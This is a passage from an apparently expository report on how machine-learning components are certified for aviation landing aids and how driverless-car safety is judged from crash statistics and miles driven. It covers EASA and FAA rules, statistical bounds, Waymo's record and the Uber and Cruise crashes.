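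Better computation can reduce the conflict. Xiang and colleagues describe a monitor that takes tens of milliseconds to calculate every state the machine could reach, which lets the complex controller stay in control longer. Other designs adjust an unsafe command just enough to make it safe, instead of switching abruptly to the backup.

All of these calculations depend on sensor readings. If the measured distance to an obstacle is off by 10 metres, braking will start 10 metres too early or too late. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that each sensor is working and that its readings are plausible, and the F-16 system stays inactive if a subsystem it relies on has failed. That prevents a false manoeuvre but leaves the pilot unprotected. The F-16 also has a terrain map that shows where the ground is, so nothing on board has to recognise a hillside. When a neural network is the only component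 that can find an obstacle or a runway in a camera image, a monitor that relies on the network's output cannot catch its errors.

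## Camera-based landing and the draft rules for certifying machine learning in aviation

Daedalean, a Swiss company, built a landing aid that depends on such a network and worked with regulators on how to certify it. Its first joint project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began in July 2019 and led to a report that EASA published in March 2020. A second ran from July 2020 to May 2021. Daedalean's project with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran from September 2020 to September 2021 and included test flights.

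EASA took much of its approach to machine learning from these projects. Its central idea, which it calls learning assurance, is evidence about the data, training and testing that produced a model. This evidence must take the place of the traceability from requirements to code used under DO-178C.

### From pixels to a landing path

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the system that Daedalean flew for the FAA. The system guides the pilot of a small aircraft towards a hard-surface runway in daylight and clear weather, using a forward-facing camera as its only external sensor. One network, helped by a conventional tracker, finds runways in the full image. Once the system locks on to one, another network estimates the runway's outline from a cropped image. Conventional software then calculates the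 aircraft's position relative to the runway, smooths the result over time, and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct descent path.

The system needs machine learning only to find the runway's outline in the image, and the rest is geometry. For example, in an image from a camera with a focal length of 5,000 pixels, a 30-metre-wide runway 1,500 metres away is 5,000 × 30/1,500 = 100 pixels wide. If the network measures 101 pixels, the calculated distance falls by about 15 metres. Engineers can check this formula and calculate how much each pixel of error changes the distance, but they cannot derive how often the network will be wrong by one pixel or by fifty.

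Balduzzi and colleagues cite figures showing that 41% of accidents involving small non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing. Airliners have long landed automatically by following radio beams, but that requires equipment on the ground, and satellite signals can fail or be jammed. A camera can guide a landing without ground equipment or satellite signals. Programmers can write runway-finding software by hand, but Balduzzi and colleagues say it is far less accurate than a trained network.

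On 31 March 2021, with FAA researchers present, the team flew eighteen approaches in Florida in an experimental Cessna 182. Balduzzi and colleagues report that the system performed well and that they understood the cases where it failed. The flights show that the system can work, but there were too few to establish how reliable it is. Even eighteen flawless approaches would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 15%.

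The pilot could see the runway and land without the guidance if it was wrong, so the project treated light aircraft as a low-risk first use. Balduzzi and colleagues also analysed a version for fully autonomous landing, where nobody would be monitoring the guidance.

### The W-shaped process

Aircraft engineers often draw development as a V. They work down one side from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and up the other side through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA and Daedalean turned the V into a W by adding steps for data and learning in the middle.

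The engineers first write down what the runway network must achieve and define its operational domain, the conditions under which they declare it fit for use. These conditions include the weather, the time of day, the location and the aircraft's position. The engineers then collect images that cover this domain, and people mark the runway in each one.

The engineers divide the images into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to choose between candidate networks. They keep the test set aside until they have chosen one, because a network picked for its high score on certain images will look better on those images than it really is. This rule is easy to misstate, and *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the report on the second EASA project, corrects a misleading passage about it in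 the report on the first.

The engineers then move the network to the aircraft's own computer, which usually has different hardware and software from the machines used for training. They may also have to change the network to make it run fast enough. They therefore test it again to confirm that it still performs as it did. Finally, they check independently that the data were suitable and that the team used them properly, and then return to ordinary tests of the whole system.

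Balduzzi and colleagues also checked what the network had learned. They blurred small squares of an image one at a time and measured how much the network's answer changed, which shows whether it relies on the runway or on something beside it. They did this for approaches in the Czech Republic, Switzerland and Florida.

### Data that match the world

The process has two main requirements for the data. The labels must be accurate, with small errors that average out to zero. The set of images must be complete and representative, meaning that it contains enough images and that different kinds of images appear in the same proportions as in real flights.

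Nobody has a good way to check the second demand. EASA commissioned a two-year project called MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) from the risk management company Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The project studied transcription of air traffic control speech, detection of damage on aircraft, and the ACAS Xu networks. Its final summary, *MLEAP* (Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, May 2024), identifies more than fifteen factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. The team tested the most promising tools, and none could isolate even a few of these factors. The tools gave useful but vague results that experts had to interpret.

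Measuring how much of the world a data set covers is difficult partly in principle, because it requires knowing everything the world contains. Belkacem and colleagues also describe a conflict between teaching a network rare cases and keeping its training data in realistic proportions. The network learns rare cases properly only if they appear more often in training than in reality.

Suppose that 1% of the test images show a runway partly covered by snow, and that the network fails on 10% of these and on none of the others. Its overall error rate is 0.1%, which is correct for the aircraft's flying as a whole, but its error rate on snowy runways is 10%. An assessor therefore needs separate results for each condition that might matter, and someone has to identify those conditions first.

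### What a million test images can show

If the data are representative, statistics can limit how much worse the network will do on new images. Balduzzi and colleagues call this a generalisation bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error < measured error + ε

Here the true error is the network's average error over everything it could meet in its operational domain, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and ε is the margin. For a finished network and n independent test images, each of which it gets right or wrong, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

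ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With a million images and δ = 10⁻⁶, the margin is √(13.8/2,000,000) ≈ 0.0026, or 0.26 percentage points. A network that gets 0.10% of the test images wrong could therefore get up to 0.36% wrong in service. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

A tighter calculation is possible if the network makes no mistakes in the test. A network with a true error rate of p processes n images without a mistake with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a million images, this probability falls below one in a million once p exceeds about 14 in a million, so a flawless test rules out any higher rate. Ruling out an error rate above one in a billion would take almost 14 billion images without a mistake.

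The requirement that observations be independent makes the task even harder. A three-minute approach filmed at ten frames a second yields 1,800 images of the same runway in the same light, so a million such images come from only about 556 approaches. If each approach counts as one independent observation, the margin grows from 0.26 to about 11 percentage points. Balduzzi and colleagues measured how long the network's errors persist across frames, because conventional filtering can smooth out only brief errors.

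It would be convenient to use the training images for the bound as well, since there are usually far more of them. But training has already selected the network to do well on those images, so the bound must hold for every network that training could have produced. If there are M of these, ln M joins the formula:

ε = √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Choosing the best of ten finished candidates raises the margin for a million images only slightly, from 0.26 to 0.28 percentage points. But training a network with k 32-bit weights selects one of 2³²ᵏ possible networks. With 25 weights, the margin is 1.7 points. With a million weights, it is about 330 points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%.

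Researchers have found much tighter bounds than this simple one, though not tight enough. Belkacem and colleagues report that the bounds they selected were precise for moderately sized networks and inconclusive for deep ones. They also warn that some measures based on the size of the weights get worse as networks generalise better. A separate test set avoids the problem because the first formula does not depend on the size of the network. However, each test image has to be new, representative and correctly labelled.

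### Why formal proof helps less

The verifiers that succeeded on ACAS Xu cannot replace these statistics, even though a proof does not need a sample. They need a specification, and no one can write down which arrays of pixel values show a runway in rain or low sun, or with trees hiding a corner. An engineer who could write that rule could program it directly and would not need a network.

Most of what can still be proved is local robustness, for example to changes of two brightness levels out of 255 in each pixel of one photograph. But if the aircraft moves a metre to one side, pixels along the runway's edge change far more than that, from dark grass to pale concrete, so the proof for one video frame may not cover the next.

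Belkacem and colleagues similarly concluded that, with current technology, most provable robustness and stability properties are local, although some global proofs are possible for networks with few enough inputs. They still consider formal methods worthwhile in combination with statistical tests.

Their experiments confirmed and extended the findings about formal methods in ForMuLA, a study that EASA and Collins Aerospace published in 2023. ForMuLA examined how far formal methods could supply evidence for learning assurance, using a network that estimates how much useful life a mechanical part has left. Requirements are easier to write for such a network than for one that processes camera images. For instance, an engineer might demand that more wear never increases the estimate. ForMuLA is therefore better evidence for using formal proof on networks that take physically meaningful sensor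 readings than on networks that take images.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

The statistical bound also stops applying if the aircraft meets something outside its operational domain. Cima and colleagues call it an essential prerequisite to check that inputs come from the distribution identified during development. A separate component of Daedalean's system does this by scoring how unusual each image is and flagging those that score above a threshold.

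One common design is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. It learns to do this well for the kind of data it was trained on, so an input it rebuilds badly is probably unfamiliar. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, used an autoencoder in an experimental system that measures voltage at different currents to recognise which lights are plugged into an aircraft's electronics. If the system mistook another device for a light, it might send the wrong commands and start a fire.

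Such a detector rejects many good images if its threshold is strict and lets unfamiliar ones through if the threshold is loose. Balduzzi and colleagues show examples that their detector missed. If one approach in 1,000 presented the camera with something unfamiliar, the detector missed 5% of these, and the network gave dangerous guidance in half of those missed cases, one approach in 40,000 would have dangerous guidance and no warning. A pilot looking out of the window would probably notice the error, but an autonomous aircraft would need another sensor.

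Testing the detector raises the original problem again, because engineers can test it only on the unfamiliar inputs they have thought of, such as night scenes, fog and motorways that look like runways.

### What became of the products

Daedalean planned to sell its technology as an aid for pilots. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* reported that the company was working with the avionics manufacturer Avidyne on systems that owners could fit to existing light aircraft and helicopters.

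In August 2025 the drone developer Destinus agreed to buy Daedalean for about $225 million in cash and shares (Alcock, *Drone Developer Destinus Acquires AI Pioneer Daedalean*). Destinus began in 2021 by developing hypersonic aircraft before turning to drones. Ukraine already uses Destinus's Ruta cruise missile (Warwick, *Uncrewed Startup Destinus To Buy AI Avionics Developer Daedalean*). Aerospace Testing International (2025) later reported that the purchase was complete. Destinus's chief executive, Mikhail Kokorich, said that Daedalean's engineers would help it deploy autonomous systems on interceptors, cruise missiles and drones, and would continue to work on civil aviation (full statement in MergerLinks, 2025).

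Daedalean had not announced a certified landing system by then. Certification may have been the obstacle, but a small company may also run short of money or customers. The sale moves the technology towards aircraft with nobody on board, where a wrong answer endangers no passengers and civil certification matters less.

### EASA's levels and draft rules

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. EASA (2026) described four levels to a conference of aviation authorities in September:

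| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct contact with a user and no link to a decision |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide |
| 2 | Decides and acts automatically while a person oversees it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

Daedalean's landing aid is Level 1, because the pilot still flies the aircraft. These levels are separate from the software levels A to E, which rate the harm a failure could do. A Level 1 aid that shows a wrong descent path close to the ground could still cause an accident.

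EASA has set out its position in a series of concept papers. The second issue, from March 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 and includes the Daedalean system as a worked example. EASA describes it as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. It restricts learned components to the less critical functions. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, EASA will not at first accept learned components that include items at level A or B, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. They attribute this to limited operational experience with machine learning and the lack of accepted assurance techniques.

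EASA published the first proposal for actual rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The agency was responding to the European Union's AI Act, which requires aviation rules to take account of the Act's demands on high-risk systems. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that it deals with systems that learn from data. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the proposal deliberately limits, at first, how critical the systems can be and does not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. The ban on learning in service would rule out a controller like the one on NASA's F-15, but developers could still retrain a model on the ground and install the new version through a controlled change.

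The public comment period closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not yet published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), and a further proposal will have to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Until then, EASA can set special conditions for individual projects.

EASA proposed a third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026, with comments closing on 12 August. It adds Level 3, as well as symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge) and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) (EASA, 2026). mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters, reports that EASA concedes nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system, and aims instead to bound and manage the uncertainty. Because engineers cannot trace an output to the requirement that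 produced it, they rely instead on the declared operational domain to show that the output occurred under conditions for which they had tested the system.

### The joint standard and the American approach

Engineers need a technical standard that sets out how to comply with the rules. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has been writing one, ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019. In 2021 Balduzzi and colleagues expected it by the end of 2022. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports that by August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. The standard has still not appeared, and the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

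The 2025 draft covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that do not change in service. It goes up to level C, where a failure would have major but not hazardous effects, so developers cannot use it for functions that the hazard analysis puts at level A or B. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a later issue.

The FAA has started from individual products instead of general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the agency's 2024 roadmap keeps existing safety processes wherever they still work and starts with low-criticality uses, such as level D systems that advise pilots. Like EASA, the FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, whose weights are fixed, from "learning" ones, and will address the learned ones first. It also sees experimental, uncrewed and cargo aircraft as opportunities to gain experience.

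Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, tried this route with a function that recommends a cruising altitude. A small neural network replaced an algorithm that needed much more computation. The function is at level D, and the pilot can ignore its advice. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network, its operational domain, its training data and its test results. The FAA then approved a document that sets out how such evidence can satisfy the airworthiness rules. The agreed method is for a function chosen because little could go wrong, so it is weak evidence of how the FAA would treat a landing system that flies the aircraft.

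The FAA's research gives no reason to expect quick progress on harder cases. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* describes autonomous flight control and collision avoidance as promising uses of machine learning, but finds that people are still unsure how to certify them with confidence. The research ended in September 2024, almost two years before the report came out.

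Neither regulator has announced that it has certified a learned component for a critical airborne function (level A or B). Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to give its first formal approvals of AI applications by the end of 2025, but EASA's limits would keep those applications below level B. In November 2024 Luettig and colleagues wrote that, because of safety concerns, commercial aircraft contained no AI components, even in their entertainment systems.

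Civil aviation thus offers the clearest support so far for both halves of the original claim. Learned components are rare there, and the regulator cites missing assurance as a reason for keeping them out of critical functions. Its other reason is limited experience, which is harder to fix because developers cannot gain much of it with functions they are not allowed to fly.

### Is evidence about the process enough?

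Supporters of learning assurance can point out that aviation already relies on evidence about process. Regulators accept a flight control program because its developers followed DO-178C, and software developed this way has an excellent record. Nobody has measured whether the program fails less than once in a billion hours. Learning assurance applies the same discipline to data and also requires a measured error rate on new inputs, which DO-178C does not. mefby compares this to judging a student by an exam on new problems instead of by inspecting the student's brain.

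The comparison with DO-178C is imperfect, however, because a reviewer can read conventional code and the plan for collecting images, but not the function that a network learns from those images. A team could follow every step and still produce a network that depends on the painted runway numbers and fails where they have worn away. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use for this reason.

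Luettig and colleagues also found that EASA's concept paper sets objectives without enough detail on how to meet them. MLEAP was supposed to help fill in that detail, but it found no tool that measures whether data are complete and no conclusive bound for deep networks, though EASA's guidance asks developers for evidence on both points.

How much this matters depends on the failure rate a function has to meet. For large airliners, regulators accept failures with major effects up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. Assuming one landing per flight hour, showing that a system meets this limit at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 independent approaches without a failure. A thousand aircraft that each land 300 times a year could record that many in a year, with the system running in the background while the pilot flies as usual. According to mefby, the third issue of the concept paper allows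 for such "shadow operations". For catastrophic failures, the limit is one in a billion flight hours, and showing that would require three billion approaches, which would take the same fleet 10,000 years. On these figures, testing stops being practical at about level C, the draft standard's ceiling, and anything above it needs proof or an independent safeguard.

The strict limits may also lead to deaths if they keep out an imperfect landing aid that would prevent more accidents than it causes. Regulators have traditionally assessed what happens when equipment fails and given no credit for accidents it prevents. mefby reports that EASA now proposes to lower the required assurance by one level for systems that make flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. A landing aid's safety benefit depends on pilots continuing to look at the runway. EASA warns that people may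 trust such systems too much. If a pilot stops checking the guidance, the network's errors become as dangerous as they would be in an autonomous aircraft.

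## Driverless cars and evidence from miles driven

Aviation regulators have kept learned components out of critical functions, but in several American cities cars already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. These cars rely on neural networks for perception and planning, where an error can kill someone. They are the strongest counterexample to the claim that learned functions are rare in safety-critical roles.

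The main operator is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and works in 15 US cities. It provides more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Its fleet had 4,488 vehicles in November 2026 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), and the company reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

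The networks use data from cameras, radar and laser sensors to locate other road users, predict their movements and choose a path. If one sensor misses a pedestrian, another may still detect her. The car can also stop, or ask remote staff to explain a confusing scene, such as a blocked street. Remote staff can't help when a child runs into the road.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes and regularly updates its crash record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash, regardless of fault.

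| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |

Most of the counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from a standard method for rare events and are calculated as if the human benchmark were exact, so they cover chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not errors in the benchmark.

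To build that benchmark, Waymo's researchers divided the number of vehicles in police crash reports by official estimates of miles driven. They included only passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates and left out freeways. They then gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because busy city centres have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs.

They counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes because Waymo's figures count each Waymo car in a crash. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A Waymo car that crashed after 100 miles would have the same rate as the human drivers, but it would look twice as bad if compared with one crash per 200 miles.

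Police never hear about many minor crashes. Based on a federal estimate, the researchers assumed that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, which raises the figure for human drivers by almost half. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The researchers didn't apply a similar correction to crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons may understate Waymo's advantage.

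Waymo's staff did most of this work, but outsiders can check much of it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, requires companies to report crashes of automated cars, and Waymo publishes the case numbers and mileage behind its results. Its researchers also published the method in peer-reviewed journal papers. One of these, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles.

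### What critics dispute

Hawkins, transport editor at The Verge, reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, points to the miles the cars drive empty and the share of rear-end collisions.

An empty car has no passengers to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person inside. This could greatly affect comparisons of injury rates, because nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are now driven without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo replies that its figures include people outside the car and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo car itself were 95% less frequent than in the human benchmark, so empty miles cannot explain most of the improvement.

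The objection about rear-end collisions is stronger. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48% and now make up 88 of the 183. Waymo's count does not assign fault, so it does not show how many of these happened because a Waymo car braked unexpectedly.

The result also depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and some of them drive old cars. To account for the age of the cars, a study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo included a separate comparison with drivers of recent models. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's injury claims were 90% lower than for those drivers and 92% lower than for all drivers, as *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports. Nobody has a similar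 figure for sober, attentive drivers, because no one records how many miles they drive. Waymo's benchmark also does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types for every company that reports to NHTSA. If a company's cars are especially good at intersections, intersection crashes should make up a smaller share of its total. This matches the pattern in Waymo's data, but the comparison cannot show whether the cars crash less often overall.

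Other critics argue that lower total harm is not enough to establish safety. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* adds legal, regulatory and ethical criteria. For example, a fleet could halve road deaths while killing more cyclists, or save lives on average while driving in ways that would be negligent in a person. The first example does not describe Waymo, whose injury crashes with cyclists are 86% below the benchmark, but the second is harder to dismiss after the company's recent recalls.

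On present evidence, Waymo's cars very probably injure fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do. None of the objections is large enough to explain a fivefold difference. The figure for serious injuries is less certain because it depends on three crashes. Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report, so the count could rise. Two more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

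### How many miles show that a car rarely kills

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars have not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

Suppose a car has a probability p of causing a death in each mile. As with a flawless test of the runway network, the probability of a clean record over n miles is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To show with confidence C that the true rate is below p, this must be no more than 1 − C, which gives

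n = −ln(1 − C)/p

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the test must last about three times the average distance between failures. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans then suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a developer would need

3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

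without a single death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years. Waymo's whole fleet, which drove over 4 million miles a week, by Waymo's count, in early 2026, would take about 16 months.

One death during the test raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for a taxi in central San Francisco, because it includes freeways and rural roads.

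Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before selling their cars. Waymo has since driven almost the minimum distance they calculated, but its cars were carrying or serving paying passengers for most of those miles, so the public took part in the test.

### One failure in a billion hours

At an average of 30 miles an hour, human driving results in about one death per three million hours. The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is about 300 times stricter. Another reason learned functions reached cars before airliners is that the risk society tolerates on the road is high enough to measure with a large fleet.

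For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the formula requires three billion hours without a failure. Waymo's 4,488 vehicles would need about 76 years of continuous driving to reach that total. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made the general argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), where they rejected direct testing and two possible shortcuts.

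One shortcut is to track how the failure rate falls as programmers fix faults, then extrapolate the trend. But a curve that fits the data at one failure in 10,000 hours gives little reason to trust its prediction of one in a billion hours. The remaining faults may differ in kind from those already fixed, and checking the prediction takes as long as testing for that rate directly.

The other shortcut is to combine several imperfect systems. Suppose a camera system and a laser system each miss an obstacle in one hour out of 32,000. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if one in every thousand camera failures has a cause, such as heavy spray, that also makes the laser system fail, both fail together about once in 32 million hours, over 30 times more often. Engineers can test each system alone in a reasonable time, but to rule out such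 a shared cause they would have to run both together for about 100 million hours.

Butler and Finelli were writing about conventional software, so their argument is not specific to neural networks. But a learned function lacks much of the evidence besides testing that supports conventional software, so any argument that it is safe has to rely more on test results.

### Starting from prior evidence

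The formula assumes that the assessor knows nothing about the car before the test. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes conservative Bayesian inference, one reply to Kalra and Paddock, which combines prior evidence with test miles. Whenever the prior is uncertain, the method chooses the assumption that makes the car look worse.

For example, suppose design reviews and simulation justify 90% confidence that a car is at least ten times safer than the human death rate p. The most pessimistic reading puts its rate at exactly p/10 in that case, and just above p in the other 10% of cases. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car beats the human rate are

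(0.9/0.1) × e^(0.9pn)

Confidence of 95% requires odds of 19 to 1, which takes about 76 million miles instead of 275 million. This is far fewer miles, but somebody has to justify the original 90% by some means other than test driving.

The same source describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer starts with a few cars, accumulates safe miles, and uses them to justify a larger fleet. Peter Bishop and colleagues call this inevitable and offer a way to limit the risk at each stage. Waymo has done something similar, although it has also changed its software along the way.

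### New software and new cities

A safe record applies only to the system that produced it. Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Sataua that Waymo's constantly changing software and vehicles make firm conclusions difficult. Suppose a new release drives 4 million miles a week for six weeks before the next one replaces it. Even if nobody dies in those 24 million miles, they show with 95% confidence only that the death rate is below 12.5 per 100 million miles, a limit more than eleven times the human rate.

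Waymo pools data from all its software releases, as researchers did with data from several manufacturers when they studied automatic emergency braking. The pooled data can show how many injuries the programme has prevented so far. They are weaker evidence about next month's software, because retraining a network can change its behaviour in situations where nobody meant to change it.

A new city raises a similar problem. Waymo's crash data cover five areas, a third of the places where it now operates, and none has much snow. The evidence from the newest is weak. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 8.6 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about two. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. In Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about ten, a clean record is strong evidence.

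Developers partly make up for the lack of fatal crashes by counting less severe ones, such as injury crashes, which are common enough to give a useful result much sooner. But predicting deaths from injury crashes requires knowing how often they are fatal, and this may differ between automated cars and human drivers. About one in 18 injury crashes in the human benchmark was serious or fatal, compared with one in 61 for Waymo. The difference favours Waymo, but it shows that human ratios do not apply to automated cars.

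Engineers can test a new release in simulation before it reaches the road. Waymo's engineers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo also uses simulation to compare its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard.

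Simulation tests are useful for comparing releases on known dangers. Their accuracy depends on how realistically the simulated people behave and whether the simulated sensors make the same errors as real ones. The tests include only situations that somebody has recorded or imagined, and human crash records contain few examples of mistakes that only a computer would make.

### The safety case

Crash statistics are available only after software has been used on the road, so Waymo decides whether to release it using a safety case, whose central claim is "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo's account, published in 2023, divides hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle and its equipment, behavioural ones from how it drives, and operational ones from running the service. For each group, the engineers set acceptance criteria and gather evidence that the car meets them.

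Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, in *Building a credible case for safety*, offer this as a blueprint for other companies. An outside account, *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), describes how the case changes over time. Engineers build safety into the design, predict before release that the remaining risk is acceptable, and then raise or lower their confidence in that prediction based on experience on the road. A separate assessment examines whether the argument and its evidence are credible.

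*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the twelve criteria Waymo now uses to decide whether a release is ready. When it presented them, Waymo (2025) acknowledged that the industry had no consensus on how to show that an automated car is ready. In November 2025 Waymo announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme and remote assistance against industry standards and best practices (Waymo, 2025).

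An audit of the programme gives some confidence that Waymo follows a sensible process, but it does not give outsiders the evidence for a particular release. Waymo has published its method and the structure of its argument, but not the full set of test results and thresholds behind each decision. The crash record is stronger evidence under the definition of safety assurance used here, because other people can check it.

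### Uber and Cruise

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 43 miles an hour, so it was still more than 100 metres from her. With half a second to react and moderate braking, it could have stopped in about 47 metres.

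The software repeatedly switched between classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not determine that she was crossing the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software finally detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second because Uber had added a delay to avoid reacting to false alarms.

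Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, and relied on a safety driver, who was watching a video on her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, and blamed Uber's poor management of risk and Arizona's weak oversight as well. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020.

Uncertain classification is normal for a learned function and need not have killed anyone on its own. But the conventional software around the function turned that uncertainty into a loss of tracking, and Uber had removed or weakened each safeguard that could have caught the error.

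On 2 October 2023, a car with no safety driver, run by the General Motors-controlled company Cruise, injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. A human driver in another car hit her first and threw her into its path. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. *Waymo Spotlights Safety Record* recounts that its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet as it pulled towards the kerb.

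Pulling over was the car's safe fallback, and it would have been right after most collisions. It was dangerous here because the car did not know where the pedestrian was. The same dependence on perception limits any runtime monitor. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars and had not disclosed the dragging when it first met with officials. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

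### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's recent problems have mostly been traffic violations without collisions. In Atlanta and Austin, its cars drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing. In December 2025, Waymo issued a software recall for 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). It said it had finished installing the fix on 17 November.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The agency found that most of the reported incidents happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica in January 2026.

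Such a fix is hard to verify. Under the failure-free formula, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that its cars now pass fewer than one stopped bus in 10,000. It can simulate many of these encounters, but then has to show that the simulated buses are realistic.

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. It stopped them in May 2026 after cars entered construction zones, and updated its software. Barmann (2026) describes this as a six-week voluntary recall in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*. Waymo gradually resumed the trips from late July.

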